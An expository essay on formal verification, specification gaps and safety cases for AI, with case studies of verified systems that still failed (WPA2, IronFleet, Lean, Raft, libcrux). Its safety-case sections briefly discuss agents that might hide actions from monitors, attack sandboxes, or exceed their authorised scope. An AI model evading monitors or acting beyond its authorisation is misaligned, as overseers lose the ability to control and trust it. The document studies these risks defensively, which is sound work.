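The distance is often the largest change to any single pixel. Suppose a classifier for two-pixel pictures answers "stop sign" whenever 3a − 2b is positive, where a and b are the pixel values. If a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, the score is 0.8. Changing each pixel by at most 0.1 changes the score by at most 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, so the score stays positive, which proves that the label can't change. If each pixel may change by 0.2, the score can fall by 1.0, and the proof fails. The picture with a = 0.4 and b = 0.7 scores −0.2, so the classifier isn't robust at that distance.

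A real network has many layers of such sums, with simple functions between them that typically replace negative numbers with zero. A verifier can carry ranges of possible values through the layers, as above. These ranges soon become too wide to settle the question, so the verifier splits the problem into cases according to which sums are negative. Each sum whose sign is still unknown can double the number of cases, which is why large networks are hard to verify.

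A successful proof means that no attacker can change the label by altering that picture within the limit. No amount of testing can guarantee this. But the proof doesn't show that the label is right. For example, a classifier that labels everything a stop sign is locally robust at every picture and for every ε.

Also requiring the correct label at x removes that trivial solution, but only for pictures somebody has labelled. A team might prove robustness around 10,000 test pictures, but the proof won't cover a sign on the road that is half covered in snow and far from all of them. Tilting a picture slightly can also change many pixels by large amounts, although people would say it shows the same thing.

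Local robustness may even require the wrong answer. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed that small changes to a picture of a digit could make human judges see a different digit while a provably robust classifier kept the old label. The classifier satisfied its specification, which was based on the assumption that every picture within distance ε of the original should have the same label.

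People want f(x) to be "stop sign" exactly when x shows a stop sign, but nobody knows how to write "x shows a stop sign" as a formula over pixels. If somebody did, they could use that formula as the program instead of the network.

The desired property is easier to write for some networks. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues verified prototypes of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Its inputs are a few physical quantities, such as distance and speed, so the researchers could state properties that don't depend on recognizing anything, such as ones about an intruder that is far away and much slower than the aircraft.

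Verifiers have improved a lot since then. Researchers compare them in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, which α,β-CROWN won every year from 2021 to 2025. Each task pairs a network with a property that people have already stated, so the results measure progress in proving properties but not in finding them. The networks are also far smaller than the language models behind agents.

Verifying a system that acts in the world is harder still. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) reviews methods that build formal guarantees into an agent's training. These methods need an accurate model of whatever matters for safety, require the environment's behavior to be fully known, or don't scale to large problems. Delgrange thinks these assumptions don't hold in open-ended settings, where people would most want a guarantee.

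### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious proposal for overcoming these limits came from seventeen researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a guaranteed safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, and they build the guarantee from three parts:

- A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world.
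- A safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier shows that the AI satisfies the specification relative to the world model, and produces evidence that people can audit.

The guarantee may be a proof that the AI never violates the specification, an upper bound on the probability that it does, or an estimate that approaches such a bound as the verifier gets more computing time. Dalrymple and colleagues require the specification to encode how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. They also require the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification.

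This is close to McCarthy's scheme for the airport, with the world model in place of his assumptions. Barwise's warning about modelling users applies here too, and Dalrymple and colleagues answer it by letting the world model list the things a person might do instead of predicting what she will do. The verifier must then show that the specification holds for all of them. This is safe if the set is large enough, but a larger set makes the proof harder or impossible. If the user of an agent might approve anything, for instance, the verifier can't rely on her approval to prevent harm.

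They rank ways of obtaining a safety specification from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, where it encodes everything people might want in every context. At level 2, somebody writes the specification in ordinary language, such as "Stay within the scope the user authorized", and an opaque AI system interprets it. At level 3, people write formal statements about limited properties, like the three rules for files and addresses. At level 4, the specification is a logical formula, but neural networks define some of its terms. One could write "every action is authorized" in logic and train a network to recognize authorized actions, but the proof would then be only as reliable as the network.

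Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that should never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on facts about the world, which the specification would have to take into account. They consider requiring only that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but a verifier would then need a reliable way to read beliefs from a network. People also disagree about whether some outcomes are harms.

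An engineer may then choose a proxy, something easier to measure that usually accompanies the thing she cares about. The danger is that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target, which is known as Goodhart's law. In the repair example, passing tests are a good sign of a working program until an agent tries to make them pass by any available means. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may have to be very accurate if a capable system will optimize against it.

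They also consider learning the specification from examples of what people choose or approve, but different rules can fit the same examples, sometimes no matter how many there are. Suppose a user has approved every request to read a project file and has never faced a request to change one. Her record fits both "anything in the project is allowed" and "reading is allowed and writing is not". The agent could ask her which rule she means, but someone first has to think of the question. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could help by proposing specifications, criticizing them and producing cases where two candidate specifications give different results. Researchers have begun to measure how well models infer such unstated rules.

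Some of their suggestions avoid having to define the hard concept. A conservative specification forbids more than it needs to, for example by requiring that the AI has no incentive to influence anything outside its task. People can also specify a whole system when they can't specify a component. Nobody can define "recognizes pedestrians" for a car's camera network, but engineers can specify that the car must not hit anything. They still need a model of how often and where the network misses pedestrians.

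ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research, set up the Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 to develop this idea under David Dalrymple's direction. The plan was for experts and AI systems to write world models and specifications together. An AI would then propose a controller, for example for an electricity grid, and a "gatekeeper" would accept it only if it came with a guarantee that it met the specification. In late 2025 ARIA dropped a planned investment in specialized machine learning and widened its work on mathematical tools for modelling, specification and proof.

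Papers from 2026 still describe the main components as future work. Delgrange sketches a loop for a warehouse robot that must deliver a package without hitting anyone. A language model proposes a formal specification and writes a program that serves as a world model. A verifier checks the program against the specification and returns counterexamples, and the language model revises. If a corridor is blocked, the language model adjusts the specification and tries again.

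The verifier in this loop can find inconsistencies between the program and the specification. But the language model may have written both, and if it left forklifts out of both, the verifier won't detect the omission.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models* that accurate prediction alone doesn't make a learned world model safe to rely on. A planner that searches the model for the best action may favor actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically, which is another instance of Goodhart's law. For example, if the model is right about 999 possible actions and wildly optimistic about one, the planner may choose that one.

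### Turning harm into a formula

If somebody could define harm, one specification would work for many systems. A well-known attempt, *Counterfactual Harm* (Jonathan Richens and colleagues, 2022), begins with two treatments for a disease that kills half of those who have it. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction.

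Here is what happens to 100 patients, assuming that the allergy is equally common among those who would have recovered untreated and those who would have died:

| | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who survive | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Survivors who would have died untreated | – | 30 | 40 |
| Patients who die but would have survived untreated | – | 0 | 10 |

The treatments have the same survival rate, so a specification that mentions only survival can't distinguish them. But a doctor would normally prefer Treatment 1, which never kills anyone who would have lived. Richens and colleagues define harm by comparing the actual outcome with the outcome that a default action would have produced for the same person. With U for the value of an outcome to that person,

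> harm = the expected value of max(0, U(outcome under the default action) − U(actual outcome)).

If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, and the default is no treatment, the expected harm is 0 for Treatment 1 and 0.1 for Treatment 2. An AI that maximizes benefit minus some multiple of harm will therefore choose Treatment 1. Richens and colleagues also applied the definition to a statistical model for choosing drug doses, and found doses that were far less harmful than those the usual method recommended but about as effective.

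The definition requires information that experiments may not provide. A clinical trial would show 50% survival without treatment and 80% with either drug. Of every 100 patients treated, anywhere from 0 to 20 could die from the treatment when they would otherwise have lived. The trial can't narrow this range because no patient is both treated and untreated. We need a causal model of how the drug kills to get the figure of 10.

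People also have to choose the default. For a doctor, "no treatment" may be reasonable, but if an established drug already saves 90% of patients, giving either of these treatments instead looks harmful. For an agent with access to somebody's email, the default might be doing nothing or doing what a competent assistant would do, and ignoring an urgent message counts as harm only under the second. People must also choose how much weight to give harm relative to benefit, which determines whether the AI would accept one extra death of this kind to save five people.

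In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern tried to handle cases in which simply comparing what happened with what would otherwise have happened gives odd results. Suppose Ann poisons a man's coffee, and someone else would have poisoned it if she hadn't. The man would have died anyway, so by this comparison Ann didn't harm him. In an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin and then decides to keep them. Robin is worse off than if Batman had handed them over, so the comparison implies that Batman harmed him, but most people wouldn't say that he did.

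Roughly, an action harms a person under their definition if two conditions hold:

The person's outcome is worse than a default level, and taking the action instead of some alternative caused this outcome instead of a better one.

"Caused" here has the precise meaning Halpern gave it in earlier work. To test whether Ann's poison caused the death, we may hold fixed that Ben didn't poison the coffee and ask what would have happened without Ann's poison. The man would have lived, so she harmed him. Robin isn't harmed as long as his default level is life without golf clubs.

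The verdict depends heavily on the default level. Robin might reasonably expect the clubs if Batman had promised them, and then the default would be higher. The formula can represent either view, but somebody has to decide which is right. The verdict also depends on which events and alternatives somebody chooses to include in the causal model. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern could match intuitions about published examples partly because the intuitions were available when they set the defaults. For a new case that an AI encounters, a verifier would need the default in advance.

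Bengio and colleagues start at the other end in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). They take the definition of harm as given and ask how to limit its probability when nobody knows which theory of the world is true. Consider an invented case with three theories and one proposed action:

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Probability of harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
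| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 2% |
| C | 1% | 60% |

Averaging over the theories gives a probability of harm of about 0.9%, which may look acceptable even though the action is very dangerous if C is true. Bengio and colleagues therefore look for theories that are both plausible and pessimistic. One of their results relies on the fact that evidence rarely makes a true theory look very improbable. If the true theory started with probability p, then with probability at least 1 − δ its probability never falls below δ × p, however much evidence arrives. So we can discard every theory below that level and use the highest probability of harm among the remaining theories as an upper bound, which is valid with probability at least 1 − δ.

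If we think the true theory had a prior probability of at least 10% and choose δ = 5%, the cutoff is 0.5%, so theory C stays in and the bound is 60%. With δ = 50%, the cutoff is 5%, so C drops out and the bound falls to 2%, but we can be only 50% sure that it holds. A small δ may block almost every useful action, while a large δ may let the dangerous action through.

The result also assumes that the true theory is on the list. If the designers of the 1960 warning system had used this method with a list of theories in which only aircraft and missiles return radar signals, the bound would not have protected against a false alarm caused by the moon. Bengio and colleagues present their results as a step towards a practical guardrail and list open problems.

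### The objection from complexity

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), doubts that this programme can provide guarantees about the threats that motivate it. He accepts that formal verification works for software, but repeats Smith and Fetzer's point that a proof can't establish what happens in the physical world.

His more serious argument is about complexity. An engineer can model a bridge well enough because she knows which forces matter. Proving that an AI won't help create a dangerous pathogen, or won't manipulate people into doing its work, would require a model of the human body or of human society, and nobody has one that comes close to supporting a proof. Even perfect knowledge of the laws governing these systems wouldn't be enough, because a prediction also needs accurate data about the starting conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues concede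 a similar point in a footnote, which says that physics alone isn't enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic to people.

The specification is also hard to write, because people who could state precisely which effects on society are acceptable would already have solved a large part of the problem. Dickson also doubts that AI will speed up this work enough before the dangerous systems arrive.

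Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the complexity objection and gave three answers. The best is that every strategy for making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least lets people inspect those beliefs, as McCarthy's list of assumptions does. This seems right, but it justifies the world model as a way to expose assumptions, which is a more modest aim than guaranteeing safety.

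They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can choose one that depends on the parts of the world he understands, but a verifier has to bound the results of every plan the AI might adopt, including those that depend on parts nobody understands.

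Their remaining answer is to accept a probabilistic guarantee. A world model can include its own uncertainty, and the guarantee will be weaker where the model is less reliable. They calculate that if a plan provably satisfies the specification in the model for n steps, and the model goes wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then the plan satisfies the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

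With ε = 0.001, this formula gives an agent that takes 1,000 steps a guarantee of only about 37%. To get 99.9% over the same number of steps, ε must be about one in a million. The reply requires somebody to justify that number, and for interactions with people it's hard to see what evidence would be strong enough.

A different reply is to verify narrower properties. Dalrymple and colleagues mention computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesizers that can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area. Each of these properties is much easier to state than "causes no harm". If a synthesizer checks each order against a list of forbidden sequences, people can prove that it never makes anything on the list, but not that everything else is harmless. Hardware can undermine even these guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues note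 that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in the chips.

The narrower approach seems more promising for now because it yields guarantees that people can already state and check. But it doesn't answer the question that stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Narrow guarantees can reduce the harm from an agent's mistakes, though the agent may still delete the wrong files in a directory it has permission to change.

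### Safety cases

When nobody can state the desired property, people can still argue from evidence that a system is safe enough. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation do this with safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers use safety cases to explain why they think a model is safe enough to develop or release.

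A safety case starts with a claim and divides it into smaller claims until there is evidence for each. For the claim that agents in a training run won't interfere with outside computers, the argument might be that the network has no route to the internet, that monitors will detect an attempt to find one, and that staff will stop the run in time. The evidence for the first part could include a formal proof about the network's configuration. The evidence for the other two would be tests, records of earlier runs and expert judgment. No tool like a proof checker can confirm that the smaller claims together justify the main one.

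Layers of protection may be less reliable in combination than they look. A sandbox that fails in one attempt in 100 and a monitor that misses one attempt in 100 will both fail in one attempt in 10,000 if their failures are independent. But an agent that has found a way to hide its actions from the monitor may be the one that attacks the sandbox. In the worst case, the two always fail together and the risk is still one in 100. The argument that the failures are independent is therefore often more important than either failure rate.

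OpenAI adopted this approach in late September 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

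A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the process in detail. The documentation must cover how the training discourages bad behavior and how the company confines and monitors the model. A member of another team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders review the result, and each can veto the run. If a priority alert goes unanswered for too long, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI must also have a plan for pausing every affected run when somebody finds a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw.

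The dissent is a sensible safeguard, since the people who built a system tend to overlook the same things when defending it as when building it. But it works only if the dissenter thinks of the omitted case, which is hard. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that existing tests had missed failures that first appeared during limited internal use of a long-running model. The company paused access, built new tests from those failures, and then restored limited access.

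The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning and not deployment, so they wouldn't have settled whether GPT-6.1 Astra was fit for release. OpenAI based that decision on its alignment tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Somebody had to decide where that bar was and which test situations should count.

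The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the guidelines but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries that listing risks and answering each one misses any risk nobody has listed. He would also count an attempt at something forbidden as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. This is a good suggestion, because a blocked attempt is evidence about what the agent will do without the safeguard, and a record of only successful attempts would omit that evidence.

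OpenAI later proposed a similar obligation for the whole industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's leaders suggested in late 2026 that companies be required to show adequate safeguards each time their models are about to cross an agreed capability threshold. For the first threshold, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor how the models work, since OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as capability grows. It proposed basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI published its own models' scores to help establish a common measure, but the scores come from the company's internal code, and outsiders can't verify them.

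## Case reports: verified systems that still failed

Cryptographers and designers of distributed systems can often state the properties they want, and they have proved many of these properties for real systems. Some of those systems still failed, and comparing each failure with the property that was proved shows where the gap in the specification was.

### The WPA2 handshake

In 2017, WPA2 protected almost every modern Wi-Fi network. When a phone joins a WPA2 network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh key for their traffic. Researchers proved this handshake secure in 2005, and *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017) notes that no attack on it was known for more than a decade afterward. The attack presented in that paper let anyone within radio range read traffic that the key was supposed to protect.

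The attack depends on what the phone does with the key once it has it. The phone numbers its packets and combines the key with each number to produce a string of bits, the keystream. It then flips every bit of the packet where the keystream has a 1. This is safe only if the phone never uses the same number twice with the same key. Suppose it does, and the keystream both times is 1011:

| | Packet | Encrypted packet |
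|---|---|---|
| First | 0110 | 1101 |
| Second | 0011 | 1000 |

An attacker who can guess the first packet compares 0110 with 1101 and gets the keystream, 1011. She then uses it to decrypt 1000 to 0011. Guessing is usually easy because a lot of network traffic is predictable.

The attacker can make the phone repeat its numbers as follows:

1. The phone receives the third handshake message, installs the key, starts numbering its packets and sends the fourth message.
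2. The attacker blocks the fourth message.
3. The access point has had no answer, so it sends the third message again.
4. The phone installs the same key a second time and starts numbering from the beginning.

Access points resend the third message because radio messages often get lost. The phone can therefore reuse numbers even when nobody is attacking it.

Here is the property that researchers had proved, beside one that would have excluded the attack:

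| Proved in 2005 | Needed |
|---|---|
| Only the phone and the access point know the negotiated key, and each has confirmed the other's identity. | For any two packets p and q that the phone encrypts, if key(p) = key(q) and number(p) = number(q), then p = q. |

The property on the left holds throughout the attack, since the attacker never learns the negotiated key. The property on the right fails at step 4. Checking the 2005 proof more carefully could not have revealed this, because its model didn't include installing the key. In the terms used earlier, the gap was in the unmodelled surroundings.

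*Key Reinstallation Attacks* points out that the encryption method also had a security proof. Such proofs assume that packet numbers don't repeat, and the handshake proof didn't guarantee that. Both proofs were correct, but nobody had proved anything about the handshake and the encryption method together.

Verifying the phone's software against the Wi-Fi standard wouldn't have helped, because the fault was in the standard. Following the standard's suggestion to erase the key from memory after installing it could even make things worse. Widely used Wi-Fi software on Linux and Android did this, and when the third message arrived again, it replaced the negotiated key, which was still secret, with one consisting entirely of zeros.

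Vanhoef found the fault by accident, twelve years after the proof. While finishing another paper, he was rereading code from the OpenBSD operating system that he already knew well and wondered what would happen if the function that installs the key ran twice. To fix the fault, a phone only has to refuse to install a key it has already installed. Once he had asked the question, anyone could write the missing requirement in one line.

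Combining proved parts is still difficult. One part of Signal, a messaging protocol that WhatsApp also uses, keeps changing a session's keys so that the session can become secure again after somebody steals them. But two devices may have several sessions with each other. Said and Morio (2026) explain in *From Specs to Apps* that the software that creates and selects sessions prevents some stronger forms of this recovery for the conversation as a whole.

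They also extended SpecMon, an existing monitor that records an app's cryptographic operations and network messages and checks that a formal model permits them. Applying it to both apps revealed undocumented differences between WhatsApp's version of the protocol and Signal's. A monitor can detect an app that departs from its model, but only in code that runs. It also inherits the model's mistakes, so if the model had followed the 2017 Wi-Fi standard, the monitor would have accepted the second installation.

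### Wrong assumptions about surrounding software

The WPA2 proof was about a design. Proofs about code should leave less room for error, and Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, tested how much room remains. They studied three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of the same data on several computers. Developers had proved, with machine-checked proofs, that the core code of each kept the copies consistent in a precisely defined sense. Fonseca and colleagues read the code, compared the systems with one another, and tested them with lost packets, duplicated packets and disk errors. They found 16 bugs:

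| System | Code connecting it to the network and disk | Verification tools | Specification or test |
|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Verdi | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The eleven bugs in the first column came from wrong assumptions about the surrounding software. For example, Verdi's connecting code treated the result of a single network read as a whole request, so the server crashed when a request arrived in pieces. The same code deleted its old backup before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data.

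Chapar used an algorithm designed for a reliable network, but sent its updates by a method that can lose or duplicate packets. If a user changed a value from "NA" to "Request" and the network then delivered a second copy of the update that had set "NA", the server changed the value back to "NA".

One crash happened in code that Verdi's developers had generated from their proved program. A function called itself once for each request that a computer had missed. If the computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of stack, the memory reserved for such calls. The proof assumed that the stack could not run out.

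The three bugs in IronFleet's verification tools concern the trusted base and aren't specification gaps. Two of them could make the tools report success for an incorrect program.

A more recent case involves the software that runs every Lean program. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a program for compressing files, and proved it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems is:

> For all data smaller than one gigabyte, decompress(compress(data)) = data.

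*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on kirancodes.me, describes a 2026 test of lean-zip, a program proved correct in Lean. The blogger set a Claude agent to attack the program, after removing the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't give up on learning that the code had a proof. The agent used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs. After 105,823,818 runs, it had found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code but one in Lean's runtime, the C++ software that manages memory for Lean programs.

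To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes, the extra 24 being for its own records. It calculated this sum with 64-bit numbers, which start again from 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1. A file could claim to contain 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, and then

> (2⁶⁴ − 1) + 24 = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which the machine stores as 23.

The runtime reserved 23 bytes and then tried to read an enormous file into them, which could overwrite adjacent memory. A 156-byte file could trigger this fault, which affected every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026. The theorem about lean-zip is still true, because Lean's logic describes arrays of bytes but not how the runtime stores them. This is another case of unmodelled surroundings, and it shows that a single mistake in the trusted base can affect every program that depends on it.

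Sometimes the only proof covers a design, and programmers write the code separately. Raft is a widely used method for making several computers apply the same commands in the same order. Researchers have proved it correct, including with machine-checked proofs. Yet Lim, writing for Antithesis, which sells testing, reports bugs in every Raft implementation the company tested. Engineers ran three copies of each program on a simulated faulty network, sent them random commands and compared the results. In one run, the copies agreed on the first 243 commands, but then one applied a different 244th command.

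The most serious bug that Lim's colleagues describe is in HashiCorp Raft, a popular implementation of the Raft protocol. Raft divides time into numbered terms, with at most one leader in each. The bug can occur when computer A is still acting as leader of term 7 after computer B has become leader of term 8. A receives a command, but just before A records it, a routine message from B arrives and A updates its term to 8. A then records the command as if it belonged to term 8. B may have recorded a different command at the same position in that term, and the other computers have no way to determine which one is genuine.

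The proof excludes this because Raft's design treats each operation as a single step that nothing can interrupt. HashiCorp's programmers broke that assumption by handling B's routine messages separately from other work, probably to make them faster. The protocol's specification was fine, but nobody had proved that the code met it.

### Omitted cases

IronFleet's specification didn't cover repeated requests, but the omission caused no failure because the server recognized them and handled them correctly. Suppose a client asks a server to add 1 to a counter that stands at 5, and the reply gets lost. The client can't tell whether the server received the request, so it sends it again. The counter should end at 6, but a server that treats the repeated request as new will make it 7.

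Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the program to disable the server's protection against carrying out a request more than once. The changed program still passed verification because the specification had never required each request to be carried out only once. The original server had this protection because its programmers had thought of the problem, and a later programmer could have broken it without any warning from the verifier.

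IronFleet's developers confirmed that the specification lacked this requirement but disputed that it was a bug. They said they had known about the omission and that the consistency guarantee, as they understood it, didn't include the requirement. They also said that the application using IronFleet could detect repeated requests itself. Their answer is reasonable as long as the application's developers know they have to do this. The IronFleet team added a comment to the code to explain this.

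This experiment is a form of mutation testing, which means making small faulty changes to a program to see whether its specification rejects them. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that does this automatically by disabling parts of the program. The tool doesn't need a description of what users want, but if the program still passes with a part disabled, someone has to decide whether that part mattered. The tool also can't disable code that nobody wrote, so it would have had nothing to disable if IronFleet's programmers had forgotten about repeated requests too.

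The archive reader in lean-zip had no theorems proved about it, and it did not check a file's stated size. If a tiny file had a stated size of several exabytes, the program would try to reserve that much memory and crash. The ordinary unzip program first compares the stated size with the file's real size.

The theorem about compressing and decompressing doesn't cover a file like this, because an attacker makes it by hand rather than by compressing something with lean-zip. A "compress" and a "decompress" that both return their input unchanged would also satisfy the theorem, much as an empty list satisfied the first sorting specification. This is partly why a serious project needs more than one theorem, and lean-zip has other proofs that cover parts of the compression format itself.

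Chapar's test bug was a misformalization. In the test, one user uploads a photo and then posts the word "Uploaded". A second user who sees the post should also be able to see the photo. But the test checked that the post wasn't empty, and only after finding that it said "Uploaded", so the check could never fail. The fix was to check the photo instead.

### A wrong specification beside correct code

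In the cases so far, the specification allowed too much or the model left something out. The 2026 dispute about libcrux, a cryptographic library from Cryspen, includes the opposite fault, a specification that correct code can't satisfy. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs.

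The clearest one concerns ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on a secret key that should resist attacks by quantum computers. To save space, ML-KEM compresses numbers between 0 and 3328 into d bits and later expands them again. Both steps involve dividing and rounding to the nearest whole number. A common way to do this is to add half of the divisor before dividing and then drop the remainder. Compression divides by 3329, so the programmer adds 1664. Expansion divides by 2ᵈ, so the right amount to add is 2ᵈ⁻¹. The specification added 1664 in both:

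> Specified: (3329 × x + 1664) / 2ᵈ
>
> Correct: (3329 × x + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ

With d = 4, expanding 0 should give 0, but the specification gives 1664/16 = 104. The libcrux code used the correct formula. According to Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), the error had been in the specification since the first version of the file, in August 2024.

Even people looking for mistakes in such formulas can easily make them. Symbolic Software, Kobeissi's company, claims that the specification and the standard disagree on every input for the five values of d it lists. But for d = 11, the two formulas agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 inputs, including 0. This error doesn't affect the main finding.

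A specification that excludes correct code normally makes the proof fail, but here the proof never ran. The developers had set the proof checker to accept the claims in some files without proof, including the file that connects the encryption code to the specification. Symbolic Software reports that the project's documentation still listed the encryption code as verified for correctness.

The encryption specification also had an error, and again the code was correct. The specification added two polynomials written in different forms, which is like adding a temperature in Celsius to one in Fahrenheit. A comment beside the code described the right calculation. Elsewhere, an intermediate claim in a proof was that certain 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4095, each fit in a single bit. A programmer had apparently copied the claim from the one-bit version and forgotten to change the bit width.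 The build skipped this proof by default because it was slow.

These three faults are misformalizations, and running the proofs should have exposed all of them. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) describes the remaining fault, which was in an assumption. Some proofs about digital signatures relied on an incorrect formal description of how an Intel processor multiplies numbers. A proof checker accepts assumptions as given, so running those proofs wouldn't have revealed the error.

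Bhargavan (2026), Cryspen's chief scientist, answered the company's earlier critics in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. He wrote that recent bugs in libcrux were in unverified parts, that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code, and that he would be interested to hear of one. Symbolic Software published the three ML-KEM faults in response. Bhargavan also wrote that every change has to pass verification again before the project accepts it, but Symbolic Software says the setting needed to run the slow proofs appears nowhere in the project's automated checks.

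Bhargavan's claim about the code still largely holds despite these faults, because the running code was correct in both cases where the specification was wrong. But people choose a verified library because somebody has proved that its code follows the standard, and nobody had proved that for these parts. They were correct for the usual reasons, such as careful programming and testing.

Kobeissi also compared libcrux with Amazon's verified cryptographic code. He found the same kinds of failure there, but the two projects differed in how well they documented what they had proved and whether they ran the proofs automatically. A later paper, *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026), examines the tool that translates libcrux's code into a form suitable for proof, and reports that the translation can change the meaning of the code. If so, a proof may apply to a slightly different program from the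 one people run.

### Why most faults lay outside the proofs

In defense of verification, most of these faults were in parts that nobody had proved. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for protocol errors in the three systems they studied and found none, although unverified distributed systems often have such errors. Both faults in the lean-zip case were outside its proofs, as were nine of Kobeissi's thirteen. Bhargavan reports a similar pattern for HACL*, an older library with 245,000 lines of verified source code. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications, while users more commonly found bugs in about 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code.

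Raft is the best comparison because it has both a verified implementation, from Verdi's developers, and an unverified one, from HashiCorp's. Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol violations in Verdi's code, while Antithesis found violations in every implementation it tested. The testers and methods differed, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but the contrast is what we would expect if proofs about code prevent this kind of error.

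In a post to a system safety mailing list, Derek Jones fairly objects to comparisons of this sort, arguing that a verified system should be compared with systems that received the same resources but used other techniques (Jones, 2017, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*). A proof may take years, and a team that tested for that long would also have found many bugs. Inc. Russia reports that Antithesis's chief executive, Will Wilson, says the company spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found more faults by running its own tests. The article doesn't identify the proved properties or the faults, so we can't tell which kind of gap was responsible.

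These cases show how gaps arise but not how often, because people publish the faults they find in verified programs but rarely report that a program kept working. Some of the investigators also have a commercial interest in the result, since Antithesis sells testing and Symbolic Software sells audits. The study by Fonseca and colleagues is better evidence because they chose their systems before they knew what they would find, but they warn against generalizing from three systems and 16 bugs.

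The counts probably understate specification gaps in particular, because testers notice crashes and a weak specification doesn't cause them. The case omitted from IronFleet's specification produced no wrong results, so Fonseca and colleagues had to break the program deliberately to demonstrate the gap. The 105 million runs of lean-zip mainly searched for crashes and memory errors, which Lean largely prevents even in unverified programs, so they tested the language more than the theorem.

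In each of these cases, once somebody had found the fault, people could write down what the specification or the model should have contained. This may be partly a selection effect. People call a system verified after they have proved something about it, so the reports come from fields where useful properties were already known.

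## Machine-checked mathematics: whether the right statement was proved

People and AI systems have sometimes proved statements other than the intended ones, even in mathematics, where specification gaps should matter least. A famous conjecture is already a precise statement, often one line long, and its truth doesn't depend on how a machine, a network or a user behaves. If a formal statement matches the conjecture, a valid proof settles the question.

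### The Riemann Hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude, the company's language model. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge released the proof as 17.4 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files rather than as an ordinary paper, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. Reading it at ten lines a minute for eight hours a day would take about ten years.

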